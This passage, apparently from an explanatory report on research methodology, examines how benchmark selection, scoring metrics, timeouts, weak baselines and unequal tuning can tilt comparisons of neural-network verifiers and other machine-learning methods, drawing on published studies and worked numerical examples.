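A different tool won for each combination of hardware (CPU or GPU) and image collection (digits or photographs). If nnenum's developers had tested only on digits, they could have reported a near tie for first place among CPU tools, but nnenum came last on photographs. Among GPU tools, BaDNB came last on digits and first on photographs.

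Combining the leading verifiers brought only a modest gain, although each verifier does solve some instances that others do not, as König and colleagues emphasise. On digits, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 instances when each had half an hour, only 18 more than VeriNet solved alone in an hour. On photographs, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, 48 more than Neurify alone. In each of the four contests, the winner solved at least 94 per cent of the instances that at least one tool of its kind could solve. The choice of image collection therefore mattered more than the mixture of instances within it, because a tool could be close to unbeatable on one collection and mediocre on the other.

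Other features of the benchmarks also changed the ranking. On digits, Marabou fell well behind most other CPU tools at small values of ε but matched or beat them at large ones. On networks with the tanh activation function, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 digit instances and none of the 600 photograph instances, while β-CROWN solved 319 digit instances and 497 photograph instances.

The two image collections also differed greatly in how often the property held. At least one GPU verifier solved 2,308 of the ReLU digit instances, and the property was true in 2,180 of these. For photographs, it was true in only 102 of the 2,364 solved instances, so BaDNB must have solved at least 2,230 of its 2,332 by finding counterexamples. A program that only searched for counterexamples could in principle have solved 2,262 photograph instances, more than either β-CROWN or MN-BaB did. When the team counted only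 true properties, MN-BaB no longer added much to the other two tools on photographs. The total number of photograph instances solved would therefore be of little use to a buyer who needs proofs of safety.

Some differences came from the software rather than the underlying algorithms. The team ran each tool with its default settings, as a typical user might, and many runs ended in errors. All 1,312 of BaDNB's failures on digits were errors, such as those caused by unsupported network structures, rather than timeouts. Each of the five CPU tools failed in a similar way on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 photograph instances. These failures matter to users, but they do not show that an algorithm is slow or weak.

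This helps to explain a conflict with the results of the 2022 neural network verification competition. When König and colleagues analysed those results, β-CROWN outperformed the other GPU tools on almost every instance. They think the most likely reason for the difference is that the competition used only 17 networks for local robustness, while their own study used 79. But the competitors had also adapted their programs to the benchmarks beforehand, which should have removed many of the errors. Both explanations are plausible, and the comparison cannot distinguish between them.

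Incompatible software also gives developers an innocent reason to choose favourable problems. The original version of Neurify was hard-coded for one verification problem, and Xu and colleagues could use it more widely only because other researchers had modified it. The modified version came with the framework in *DNNV* (2021), which translates networks and properties into the formats that different verifiers accept. Without such a translator, a team will naturally test on problems that its own program can read, and rival tools may fail on them for trivial reasons.

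### Reliance on a few old problems

König and colleagues also say that researchers usually test new verifiers on a few benchmarks, often created solely to evaluate the new method, and that it is often unclear how they chose the baselines. As a result, several methods have been presented as the state of the art although nobody had compared them directly. König repeated this criticism in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025), so in his view the practice had continued. Neither work counts the papers that followed this practice, and the description rests on König and colleagues' knowledge of the field.

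One benchmark created in this way has become a standard. It comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) explains that the system's designers first stored the advice in lookup tables of about two gigabytes, then compressed them into 45 small neural networks. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and direction to the other aircraft. Its five outputs correspond to a strong or weak turn left or right, and no turn.

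*Reluplex* (2017) introduced the verifier of the same name and demonstrated it on the ACAS Xu networks. In *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, Li and Nguyen (2025) cite ACAS Xu as a well-known first-party benchmark, their term for one that a verifier's developer creates to evaluate their own tool. ACAS Xu is still in use, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), which presents a verifier called SABRE, tests it on ACAS Xu, two MNIST benchmarks, CIFAR and a set of traffic signs.

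Developers who test on another team's old benchmark, such as ACAS Xu, have less freedom to pick problems that favour their tool. Readers can also compare the results with those in earlier papers.

Familiar problems become less useful for comparing tools as the tools improve. If every verifier solves 90 of 100 instances, the comparison depends on the other ten, and a lead of three instances may come from one network. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduces the verifier NeuralSAT, warns that the usual benchmarks encourage developers to add shortcuts, such as a quick search for counterexamples or a single rough calculation of the output range. These shortcuts are useful in practice, but a benchmark they can solve does not test the main algorithm. Developers have also had years to tune their verifiers to ACAS Xu, so good results there may not carry over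 to new networks.

Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 neurons, fewer than most image classifiers, so a tool that splits input ranges can do well on it and fail on photographs. The properties usually checked also concern a single calculation by one network, whereas a collision depends on a series of turns and on the movement of both aircraft. Sheikhi and Bak therefore argue that proving these properties does not show that the whole system works correctly. They propose harder problems that include the aircraft's motion, and they considered the most complete of these beyond the tools available in 2023.

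### Generating benchmarks systematically

Researchers can reduce the developer's freedom to choose benchmarks by generating the problems with a program. Xu and colleagues built GDVB for this purpose. The user supplies a seed (a realistic network with a property to verify) and a list of features to vary, such as the number of neurons, the number of layers and the size of the region covered by the property. GDVB then produces variants of the seed and trains each new network to imitate the original.

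Testing every combination of features would take too long. With seven features and five or six settings for each, there are more than 100,000 combinations. GDVB instead makes sure that every possible pair of settings occurs in at least one problem. Suppose there are three features, each at either 100 or 50 per cent of its original value. There are eight combinations, but four are enough:

| Problem | Neurons | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
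|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each neuron in a fully connected layer receives all the outputs of the previous layer, while each neuron in a convolutional layer receives only those from a small patch. Any two columns contain all four pairs of settings, so a tool that fails only on, say, small networks with many convolutional layers will be tested on at least one such problem.

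The team generated 30 problems from a digit classifier and 44 from DAVE-2, a network with about 82,000 neurons that steers a car from camera images. It trained every network five times to allow for random variation. It then tested nine verifiers, some of them versions of the same program. On the digit problems, the two best tools typically solved more than 20 of the 30, while the weakest group solved between 0 and 8. On the DAVE-2 problems, even the best solved fewer than half, and BaB solved none.

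On the generated problems, Reluplex also seemed to do better than Planet on small networks with only fully connected layers, but worse on larger networks or those with convolutional layers. Developers of either tool could therefore have made it look better than the other by using a benchmark with only one type of network. Neurify's own published benchmark, a reduced version of DAVE-2, had many neurons and inputs but covered few of the possible combinations of features.

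GDVB does not remove the developer's choices entirely, since somebody still has to pick the seed, the features and their settings. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out a feature can produce misleading results. They left out the activation function because only one family of tools in their study could handle anything except ReLU. Leaving it out allowed all nine verifiers to run but hid an advantage of that family.

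Verifier developers can also use a generator to build their own tests. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) introduces a verifier called VeriStable and uses the generator GDVB to create hard problems for it. The developers ran two leading rival verifiers for 200 seconds on each of 608 candidate problems and ended up with 90. The aim was reasonable, because easy problems cannot separate good tools, but filtering with rivals can create a bias. Suppose two equally good tools each solve half of the candidates quickly, and whether one solves a problem quickly is unrelated to whether the other does. If the developers of one tool discard everything the other solves quickly, their own tool will still solve half of the remaining problems quickly and the rival will solve none quickly. A longer time limit in the final test would reduce this handicap but might not remove it.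 A fairer filter would apply the same rule to every tool, including the new one.

Li and Nguyen take a different approach with ReluSplitter, a program that makes existing problems harder without retraining the network. It replaces a stable neuron with several neurons that together compute the same result. In their example, a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), where x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The sum inside the brackets lies between 3 and 7, so it is always positive and a verifier has only one case to consider. ReluSplitter replaces this neuron with three:

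a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5)

b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5)

m = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

The difference a − b always equals x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, so m equals the original output. But the sums inside a and b can be positive or negative, so both neurons are unstable. The original network had two unstable neurons and the new one has four, so the number of possible combinations rises from 4 to 16. Since the two networks always give the same output, the correct answer to the instance stays the same.

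On one MNIST benchmark, this change made leading verifiers more than five times slower on average. On two others, some instances that had been solved in less than two minutes were still unsolved after 20 minutes. The annual competition has since adopted ReluSplitter problems, and Ladner and colleagues list ACAS Xu among the benchmarks used as seeds.

ReluSplitter keeps old benchmarks difficult, but the difficulty it adds is artificial. Engineers do not deliberately build networks with redundant pairs of neurons, and a developer could write a routine that recognises and removes them. The transformation also targets tools that branch on unstable neurons, so it may slow them more than it slows tools that split inputs. A third approach, in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), generates networks whose robustness is known in advance.

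### When a narrow choice is fair

A benchmark does not have to cover everything. Engineers who build a verifier for aircraft controllers need to know how it performs on aircraft controllers, and adding photograph classifiers would obscure the answer. Xu and colleagues say that a good benchmark must represent real uses as well as be diverse, and they note that randomly generated logic problems may not resemble any problem users want to solve. GDVB starts from a seed network for this reason. In forecasting, Roque and colleagues observe that developers often choose data to suit a method's purpose, for example by testing long-range methods on data suited to long-range forecasts.

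Long computing times can also justify a small selection. Dau and colleagues praise a paper whose authors explained that they tested on 17 data sets with relatively few cases because their algorithm was slow. Readers can check this criterion, and they know that the results may not apply to large data sets. Dau and colleagues are less accepting of authors who say they lacked space, since one small chart can show the results for any number of data sets.

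The defence works only if the claim is as narrow as the test. Success on ACAS Xu supports the claim that a verifier is good at checking small controllers with a few inputs. *Reluplex* went further and took this success as a sign that the technique had much potential for real-world networks. The wording was cautious and the hope was reasonable in 2017, but 45 similar networks from one aircraft system could not show how the method would perform on other designs.

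Developers who limit their claim to one domain can still select benchmarks within it. If there are 20 benchmarks for aircraft controllers and the developers report four, the calculation at the start of this section applies unchanged. They need a reason for choosing those four that does not depend on how their tool performed.

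## How can the choice of metric change which tool wins?

Suppose two verifiers, A and B, try the same ten instances with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. A solves six of them in 2 seconds each and runs out of time on the other four. B solves nine in 20 seconds each and runs out of time on one. Each developer can truthfully report a win:

| Metric | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances solved | 6 | 9 | B |
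| Mean time over solved instances | 2 s | 20 s | A |
| Mean time, each timeout counted as 100 s | 41.2 s | 28.0 s | B |
| Mean time, each timeout counted as 200 s | 81.2 s | 38.0 s | B |
| Instances solved with a 10-second limit | 6 | 0 | A |

The number of instances solved doesn't measure speed, so an answer after 99 seconds counts as much as one after one second. The mean time over solved instances leaves out every failure. It also averages A's time over six instances and B's over nine, and the extra three may be the hardest. A tool that solved one easy instance in a tenth of a second and failed on the rest would beat both on this metric.

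The third metric includes failures by counting each timeout as the full 100 seconds. A's average is then (6 × 2 + 4 × 100)/10 = 41.2 seconds, and B's is (9 × 20 + 1 × 100)/10 = 28.0 seconds. This is still lenient, since an unfinished instance might have needed hours. Many researchers therefore multiply the limit by a penalty, λ (lambda). Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2022), in *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches*, define this penalised average runtime, or PAR, which amounts to

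PAR = (total time on solved instances + λ × time limit × number of unsolved instances) / number of instances

The third row of the table uses λ = 1 and the fourth uses λ = 2. *The QBF Gallery 2023* (2026), a comparison of solvers for a class of logical formulas, also uses λ = 2, so a timeout at 900 seconds counts as 1,800 seconds. Other researchers use λ = 10. The right value depends on the user, because λ expresses how much worse a failure is than a slow answer.

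Whoever sets the time limit can also decide which tool wins. For any limit T between 20 and 100 seconds, B still solves nine instances and A six. If timeouts are counted at the limit, A's total time is 12 + 4T seconds and B's is 180 + T, so A wins if the limit is below 56 seconds and B wins if it is above. With a 30-second limit, A averages 13.2 seconds per instance and B 21.0.

An engineer who verifies an aircraft controller once, before certification, can wait 20 seconds and needs the three extra answers. A researcher who re-checks a network after every round of training might reasonably prefer tool A.

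### Reversals in real comparisons

Amadini and colleagues describe an experiment in *sunny-as2* (2020) that compared six programs that choose which solver to use for each problem, on 15 collections of problems from logic and related fields. One metric measured how far each program closed the gap between the best single solver and a perfect choice of solver every time, using PAR with λ = 10. ASAP came first on this metric and Random Forest came last. Under the scoring system of the MiniZinc Challenge, a solver competition, the two swapped places.

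The MiniZinc system compares each program with each rival on every instance. If both solve it, they split one point in inverse proportion to their times, so a program that takes 2 seconds gets 0.91 points and a rival that takes 20 gets 0.09. If only one solves it, it gets the whole point. In the example above, if B solves everything that A solves, A would score about 5.5 points and B about 3.5, even though B solves three more instances.

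ASAP solved more instances, but Random Forest was faster on 11,983 instances and slower on only 3,618. Many of Random Forest's wins were on easy problems, where the time saved hardly matters. Amadini and colleagues think it fair to call ASAP the better program, but they see faults in both metrics. On one collection, Random Forest received a penalty of 19 points, where the best possible score is 1, although it solved more than 90 per cent of the instances. Without that collection, ASAP still leads on one metric and Random Forest on the other.

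Rankings of neural-network verifiers can be more stable than this. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) reports that other ways of correcting for start-up time and scoring wrong answers changed the overall ranking only slightly. However, these adjustments were made within one scoring system and were less drastic than ranking tools by average time instead of by the number of instances solved.

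In the 2026 competition, which gave no bonus for speed, α,β-CROWN came first and Vibecheck second by official score, instances solved, counterexamples found and properties proved, according to figures from Ladner and colleagues. Lower down, the order depended on the metric. n2v came eighth by official score, but fourth by counterexamples, with 1,045, and tenth by proofs, with 632. NeuralSAT found fewer counterexamples, 998, but proved 1,639 properties. The developers of n2v could truthfully have claimed that it outperformed NeuralSAT at finding faults, but a user who needed proofs would have been much better off with NeuralSAT.

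### One study, 288 rankings

A metric is only one of several decisions that turn raw results into a ranking. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, examined four such decisions together. They took an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients. None of the 13 was a new method that the study set out to promote. The team then recalculated the ranking under every combination of these options:

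- nine choices of data sets, consisting of all 18 in the study or one of eight subsets, such as those with the most patients;
- two measures of accuracy;
- four ways to fill in a missing score when a method failed to produce a result;
- four ways to combine scores across data sets, such as the mean, the median or the number of wins.

This gave 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings. Eight methods came first in at least one of them, and four more came second. The remaining method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, ignores differences between patients but still came third at least once. Ten of the 13 methods came last or joint last in at least one ranking.

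An honest researcher is unlikely to try all 288 combinations, so the team also simulated a more realistic process. For each method, they started from the original study's settings and made the four decisions in turn, keeping whichever option gave that method the best rank. Eight methods reached their best rank under any combination, and three more came within one place of it. Eleven of the 13 needed no more than two changes.

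The measure of accuracy and the choice of data sets had the largest effects on the rankings. The C-index measures only how well a method orders patients by risk, while the integrated Brier score also reflects whether the predicted probabilities are too high or too low. When the other three decisions changed, rankings based on the C-index varied less than those based on the integrated Brier score. Rankings based on fewer data sets varied more.

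How missing scores were handled usually mattered least, whereas how timeouts are handled can decide which of two verifiers wins. This is probably because of how often tools fail. In the neutral comparison by König and colleagues, even the best CPU verifier left nearly two-thirds of the photograph instances unsolved, so the value assigned to a failure can outweigh everything else.

Nießl and colleagues warn against generalising from one study. Many of the 13 methods performed about equally well, so small changes could reorder them, and ranks don't show how small the differences were. Some outcomes were also more likely than others, since a simple reference method called Clinical Only came first or second in about half the combinations. The study shows how much freedom researchers can have when methods perform similarly, which is also when a developer most needs a favourable ranking to claim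 an advance.

### Proxy metrics

Users of a verifier want it to solve instances. In other areas of AI safety, what users want is often impossible or expensive to measure, so researchers use a proxy metric, which they expect to rise and fall with the real goal. A tool can score well on the proxy without being very useful.

To test a program that detects hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as facts, researchers need to know which of a model's answers are wrong. Many label the answers automatically with ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words may count as a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares these labels with labels from a second language model acting as judge. On 200 answers that people had also checked, the judge's agreement with the people was 0.723 and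 ROUGE's was 0.142. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the difference is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

In one test, changing the labels changed which of six detectors came first. With ROUGE labels, a detector called eRank led with a score of 0.925, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the judge's labels, eRank scored 0.678, and a detector called semantic entropy rose from fourth place to first with 0.729. The team had adapted eRank for this task, so switching to the judge's labels lowered the ranking of its own method.

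Sparse autoencoders split a language model's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. They are harder to evaluate because nobody knows the model's true features. Developers have mostly measured how accurately an autoencoder reproduces the activity while using only a few features at a time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested more than 200 autoencoders on eight metrics in *SAEBench*. A design called Matryoshka did slightly worse than its rivals on the older measures but was much better at keeping separate concepts apart.

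Some of that evidence came from two metrics the team had introduced. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) advises against using either, despite having worked on SAEBench. At some settings, scores on both metrics fell as training continued, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder was better than a trained one. Matryoshka also did well on other metrics, so its advantage does not depend only on these two.

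Chanin also found that the metrics agreed more when the autoencoders were very different (a rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 is full agreement) than when they were variants of one design (0.08). Developers usually compare such small variants, so they could easily find a metric that favours the one they prefer.

### Explanations that nobody tried on people

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. The direct test of an explanation is whether people understand it or can use it. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, set out to count how many papers that claim human explainability had run such a test. The team, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, narrowed the literature in steps:

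| Step | Papers |
|---|---|
| Title or abstract contains terms for explainable AI | 18,254 |
| Title or abstract also contains terms for human evaluation | 253 |
| On topic after reading | 237 |
| Tested the method on people | 128 |

The 128 papers are 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254. MIT Lincoln Laboratory quotes Suh as saying the team had expected 30 to 40 per cent. The team read only the 253 papers that passed the second search, which looked for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback" but not "user study", so it could miss papers that tested on people. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated with users. The true share is therefore probably well above 0.7 per cent. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave it at only 7 per cent.

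The firmer result is that 109 of the 237 papers the team read and judged relevant, or 46 per cent, did not test their method on people, even though all 237 used terms for human evaluation in the title or abstract. Some authors said their method was explainable by design. Others compared its output with labels people had supplied earlier, which is a proxy for understanding.

A test on people can also favour the authors' method. Suh and colleagues found that many studies simply asked participants whether an output was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one containing grammatical errors. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part.

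### Metrics chosen by habit in surgical AI

Surgical AI includes programs that analyse video of operations, for example to outline instruments or recognise the stage of a procedure. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 papers on such systems from a leading 2023 conference. Only 30 per cent properly justified their choice of metric, and 20 per cent relied on the metric's popularity alone. In 80 per cent, Reinke, Li and colleagues could not tell whether the researchers had considered clinical relevance. A simpler check of 89 papers from the 2025 conference found no systematic improvement.

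Accuracy was the most common metric. When researchers count each video frame separately, accuracy does not reflect how errors are spread over time, so a program whose answer flickers between right and wrong can score higher than a steadier one. Overall accuracy may also be high even if the program makes errors during a short but dangerous part of an operation.

Even when the metric stays the same, the method of averaging scores can change which tool wins. Reinke and colleagues rescored a contest between ten programs that outline surgical instruments. The original ranking pooled all the video frames. The team tried five alternatives, such as scoring each operation or surgical phase separately before combining the scores, and four produced a different winner. Two-thirds of the 46 papers described their averaging procedure unclearly or not at all, so their readers could not have detected such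 an effect.

These figures come from systems that people might want to check, not from the tools for checking them. They also do not show that researchers chose metrics to favour their own methods. A team may copy a popular metric out of habit, and that metric may put the team's own method at a disadvantage.

### Selective reporting and favourable wording

Researchers can also report selectively by trying several metrics or whole analyses and publishing only some. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, looked for signs of this in 62 studies of cancer prediction. In 15 of them, the results did not match the analyses described in the methods section. Thirteen of the 15 added analyses, which is not necessarily harmful. The other two left some out. One reported two of its five planned algorithms, and the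 other reported only the "most robust" of its four models.

The count of two out of 62 may be too low. Dhiman and colleagues could find no protocol, a plan written before the work starts, for any of the studies, so they could detect an omission only if the researchers mentioned the missing analysis in their paper. They would have missed a team that tried five metrics and described only one.

Authors can also report every number and still mislead through emphasis. In the two-verifier example, A's developers could write in their abstract that their tool is ten times faster, and B's that theirs solves 50 per cent more instances. Both statements would be true, but a reader who saw only one abstract would miss the other tool's advantage.

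Medical researchers call such misleading presentation spin. Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, define it as distorting findings so that an AI tool seems more beneficial than it is. They examined 423 medical AI studies published in 2023:

| Practice | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strong statements in the text, such as "clearly shows" | 300 | 71% |
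| Abstract's conclusion focused selectively on significant results | 236 | 56% |
| Recommended clinical use without external validation in the same study | 101 | 24% |
| Leading words in the title | 38 | 9% |

The figure for strong statements is weak evidence of bias, since a strong result may deserve strong words. One person also did most of the coding, and a second helped only with uncertain cases. The 24 per cent is more worrying and depends less on judgement. External validation means testing a program on data from a source other than the one used to develop it. Without it, the authors had little basis for recommending the program to other hospitals.

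Critics of a method can also choose calculations that favour their case. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that detectors' scores fell by as much as 45.9 per cent after the change of labels. The score behind that figure fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which most readers would call a drop of 31 per cent. The 45.9 per cent comes from dividing the difference by the lower score instead of the original one.

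### Choosing before or after the results

Developers have to choose some metric, and choosing one that suits their tool can be fair. For example, A's developers might announce before any tests that they will count instances solved within 10 seconds, because their users re-check a network every few minutes. Readers can judge whether the reason is good, and A could still lose. If the developers instead choose the table's last row after seeing all the results, they can publish the same explanation even though they already knew A would win.

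Nießl and colleagues point out that readers of a finished paper usually cannot tell which of these happened. They accept that researchers may replace a metric late in a study if it turns out to be meaningless, provided they explain and document the change. For example, the mean time over solved instances is meaningless if a tool solved only one. If researchers also publish the results under the original metric, readers can see whether the change affected which tool won.

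Developers who know their tool's strengths can pick a favourable metric before seeing any results, just as they can pick a favourable benchmark. Their stated reason for choosing a metric therefore has to be based on what users need.

Developers also build their tools around the metric they expect. In the *International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023* (2023), a solver called Drifters spent 100 of the 600 seconds allowed for each problem on preparation. This did little harm to its rank when the ranking depended on the number of problems solved, but Drifters fell in the ranking when the organisers recalculated the results using PAR with λ = 2. They noted that its developers would not have used this strategy if the competition had adopted that metric, so the new ranking was somewhat unfair to Drifters. The same unfairness can arise in a paper that introduces a tool, because the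 authors may have spent months improving their tool on the metric they report, while the developers of rival tools were working towards a different one.

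## How do weak baselines and unequal tuning inflate a result?

A claim that one method is faster than another depends on how well the other one ran. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) gives an example from research on AI agents that speed up the software used to run language models. The best version of one small program was 10.6 times faster than the naive file at the start of the search, but only 2.03 times faster than the baseline that the search had actually improved on.

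Researchers can tilt a comparison towards their own method in four ways, often without intending to:

- They compare it with outdated results or leave out the strongest rival.
- They tune their own method but run the rival with its default settings.
- They run the rival on worse hardware or hold it to a higher standard of accuracy.
- They try many variants of their own method and report only the best.

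### Machine learning against standard equation solvers

The most thorough study of weak baselines comes from computational physics. Engineers predict how air or water will move by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as speed and pressure change in space and time. Standard programs typically divide space into a grid and approximate the solution on it. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate solutions faster.

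McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article that used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluids and compared its speed with that of a standard solver. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 reported that machine learning won, 4 that it lost and 2 that the results were similar or mixed. They then checked whether the main claim in each of the 76 followed two rules:

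1. Compare the methods at equal accuracy or at equal running time.
2. Use a standard method that is efficient for the equation in question.

Researchers often break the equal-accuracy rule by training a network on solutions from a very accurate standard solver and then timing the network against that same solver. The network's answers are less accurate, and the solver would also run faster, possibly many times faster, if it used a coarser grid and gave less accurate answers. The efficiency rule matters because the best method for an equation can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one, and even specialists find it hard to predict which method will do best.

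In 60 of the 76 articles (79 per cent), the comparison broke at least one rule. It followed both rules in 14 articles, and the other 2 were doubtful. Articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains. The 79 per cent depends on McGreivy and Hakim's judgement of what counts as efficient, but they gave articles the benefit of the doubt.

They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods:

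| Equation | Published result for machine learning | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow) | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Navier–Stokes | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Navier–Stokes | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' | 4–8 times fewer values to compute | 2–4 times fewer |
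| Burgers' | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| Burgers' and wave | Much faster | 1,000 times slower |
| Poisson | Faster | 1,000 times slower |
| Poisson | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

Machine learning lost seven of the ten comparisons, and its advantage shrank in the other three. However, seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems.

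Comparisons of verifiers can also break the equal-accuracy rule, because an incomplete verifier may stop early without deciding instances that a complete one continues to run on. To compare their speeds fairly, researchers must either let the complete verifier stop at the same point or count the instances that each tool left undecided.

A speed test also leaves out the cost of generating training data and training the network. If this takes C hours, the standard solver needs t hours per problem and the network is s times faster, the network saves time overall only after N problems, where

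N = C / (t − t/s)

With C = 100, t = 1 and s = 10, each problem saves 0.9 hours, so the network breaks even after about 111 problems. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that authors report this number. Developers who spend days tuning a verifier to a benchmark also use time up front, and the running times in their tables do not include it.

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that researchers leave out unfavourable results. In a random sample of articles, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both and none mentioned only negative ones.

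They then compared the 76 articles with 60 on physics-informed neural networks, which researchers know to be slower than standard solvers on such problems. Of the 76 abstracts, 61 (80 per cent) stated how much time or computation the method needed relative to a standard solver. Only 5 of the 60 abstracts (8 per cent) did so, and only 7 of the 60 articles reported it anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim conclude that authors highlight good speed results and rarely mention bad ones.

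This comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Articles had to compare speeds to be among the 76 but not to be among the 60, so some difference was certain from the start. Still, 53 of the 60 articles never mentioned the technique's main known disadvantage against standard solvers.

### Outdated and missing rivals

Researchers can weaken a baseline by reporting a lower score for it than others have already achieved. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, measured how common this is in research on programs that learn from connected data, such as the atoms in a molecule. He used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1 per cent of the papers analysed, at least one method had a significantly lower score than an earlier paper had reported for it.

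Many of the differences were large. In 38.5 per cent of the cases Ritzert examined, using the better figure for a rival method closed at least half of the gap between that rival and the best known method. Suppose a paper reports 80 per cent for a rival that scored 86 per cent in another paper, and the best known method scores 90 per cent. Using the higher figure would close six-tenths of the gap.

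The 67.1 per cent figure overstates how many comparisons were careless. Ritzert counted a paper if even one of its baseline scores was low, and he did not correct for the number of comparisons. The highest score in a large literature is also partly luck, and some papers may have used different test procedures. When he counted individual results instead of papers, 29.6 per cent of the scores on the worst data set were low. The problem was less common on a group of data sets with a public leaderboard, where researchers can easily look up the best results.

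A similar problem affected research on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that reported better reasoning after such training. They could not confirm the improvements because the papers reported much lower scores for the models before this training than other sources did.

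Sometimes the baseline a paper omits is very simple. Ritzert found that in 57.3 per cent of the papers that used the Cornell data set, every more elaborate method did worse than the best known result from a plain neural network, which ignores the connections in the data. Simple baselines have also matched complex methods for testing and interpreting AI systems.

### Rivals left on default settings

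Default settings can be a fair choice if every tool uses them. Weber, Saelens and colleagues (2019) point out in *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* that defaults reflect what an untrained user would get. The comparison becomes unfair when researchers tune one method extensively and leave another on its defaults. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes tests of existing tools from the viewpoint of an expert user who can install and run them but changes almost none of their settings. Developers know their own tool's options far better than such a user, so they are likely to get better results from it.

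Default settings can put a method at a severe disadvantage. Scientists use a data collection called The Well to test programs that imitate physical simulations. Its creators trained several baselines for at most 12 hours, with little or no tuning, and published the results as examples, but later researchers treated them as the best the methods could do.

Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, tuned one of the methods, the Tucker-factorised Fourier neural operator (TFNO). They tried only tens of settings per data set, kept the 12-hour limit and gave the TFNO less information about each simulation. The tuned version still had a lower error than both published versions of the Fourier neural operator on 15 of 17 tasks. On one task, the error fell by a factor of more than 75.

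After tuning, TFNO also beat all four published baselines, including two of a different design, on at least ten of the tasks. Those two baselines had received little tuning, so Pincha and colleagues decline to say which design is better, although a paper introducing TFNO could have presented the result as a clear success. They ran each final setting only once, so some of the small differences may be due to chance, but the largest ones probably are not.

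*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) retested 11 optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training. Earlier papers had reported that newer optimisers were much faster than the standard one, AdamW. Most of that advantage disappeared when all of them were tuned fairly. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

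Verifiers are also sensitive to tuning. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) notes that many of the most successful tools combine several strategies, each with its own settings, and that choosing well is hard without in-depth knowledge of the tool. König, van Rijn and Hoos automatically tuned the optimisation software inside two verifiers, reducing average computing time by factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus.

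The gain from tuning varies greatly between benchmarks. In *Cubing for Tuning* (2025), a tuned configuration of Marabou solved 216 of 235 instances in one family, while the same parallel method with default settings solved 163. Another of Marabou's parallel modes also solved 216, so the result depended on which mode the researchers used. But for the vast majority of benchmarks, the tuning program found no better strategy than the default.

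### The best of 20 settings

Trying many settings can make a tool look better even when none of them improves it. Suppose two identical tools have scores that vary by chance between settings, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. One team tries 20 settings of its own tool, reports the best score and runs the rival once. The best of 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the team's reported score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. The rival's single score is correct on average, so the tools appear about 3.7 points apart.

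The team's tool will also come out ahead 20 times out of 21, because all 21 scores come from the same distribution and each is equally likely to be the highest. Trying five settings would give an average lead of 2.3 points and trying 100 would give 5.0, so the first few trials provide much of the advantage.

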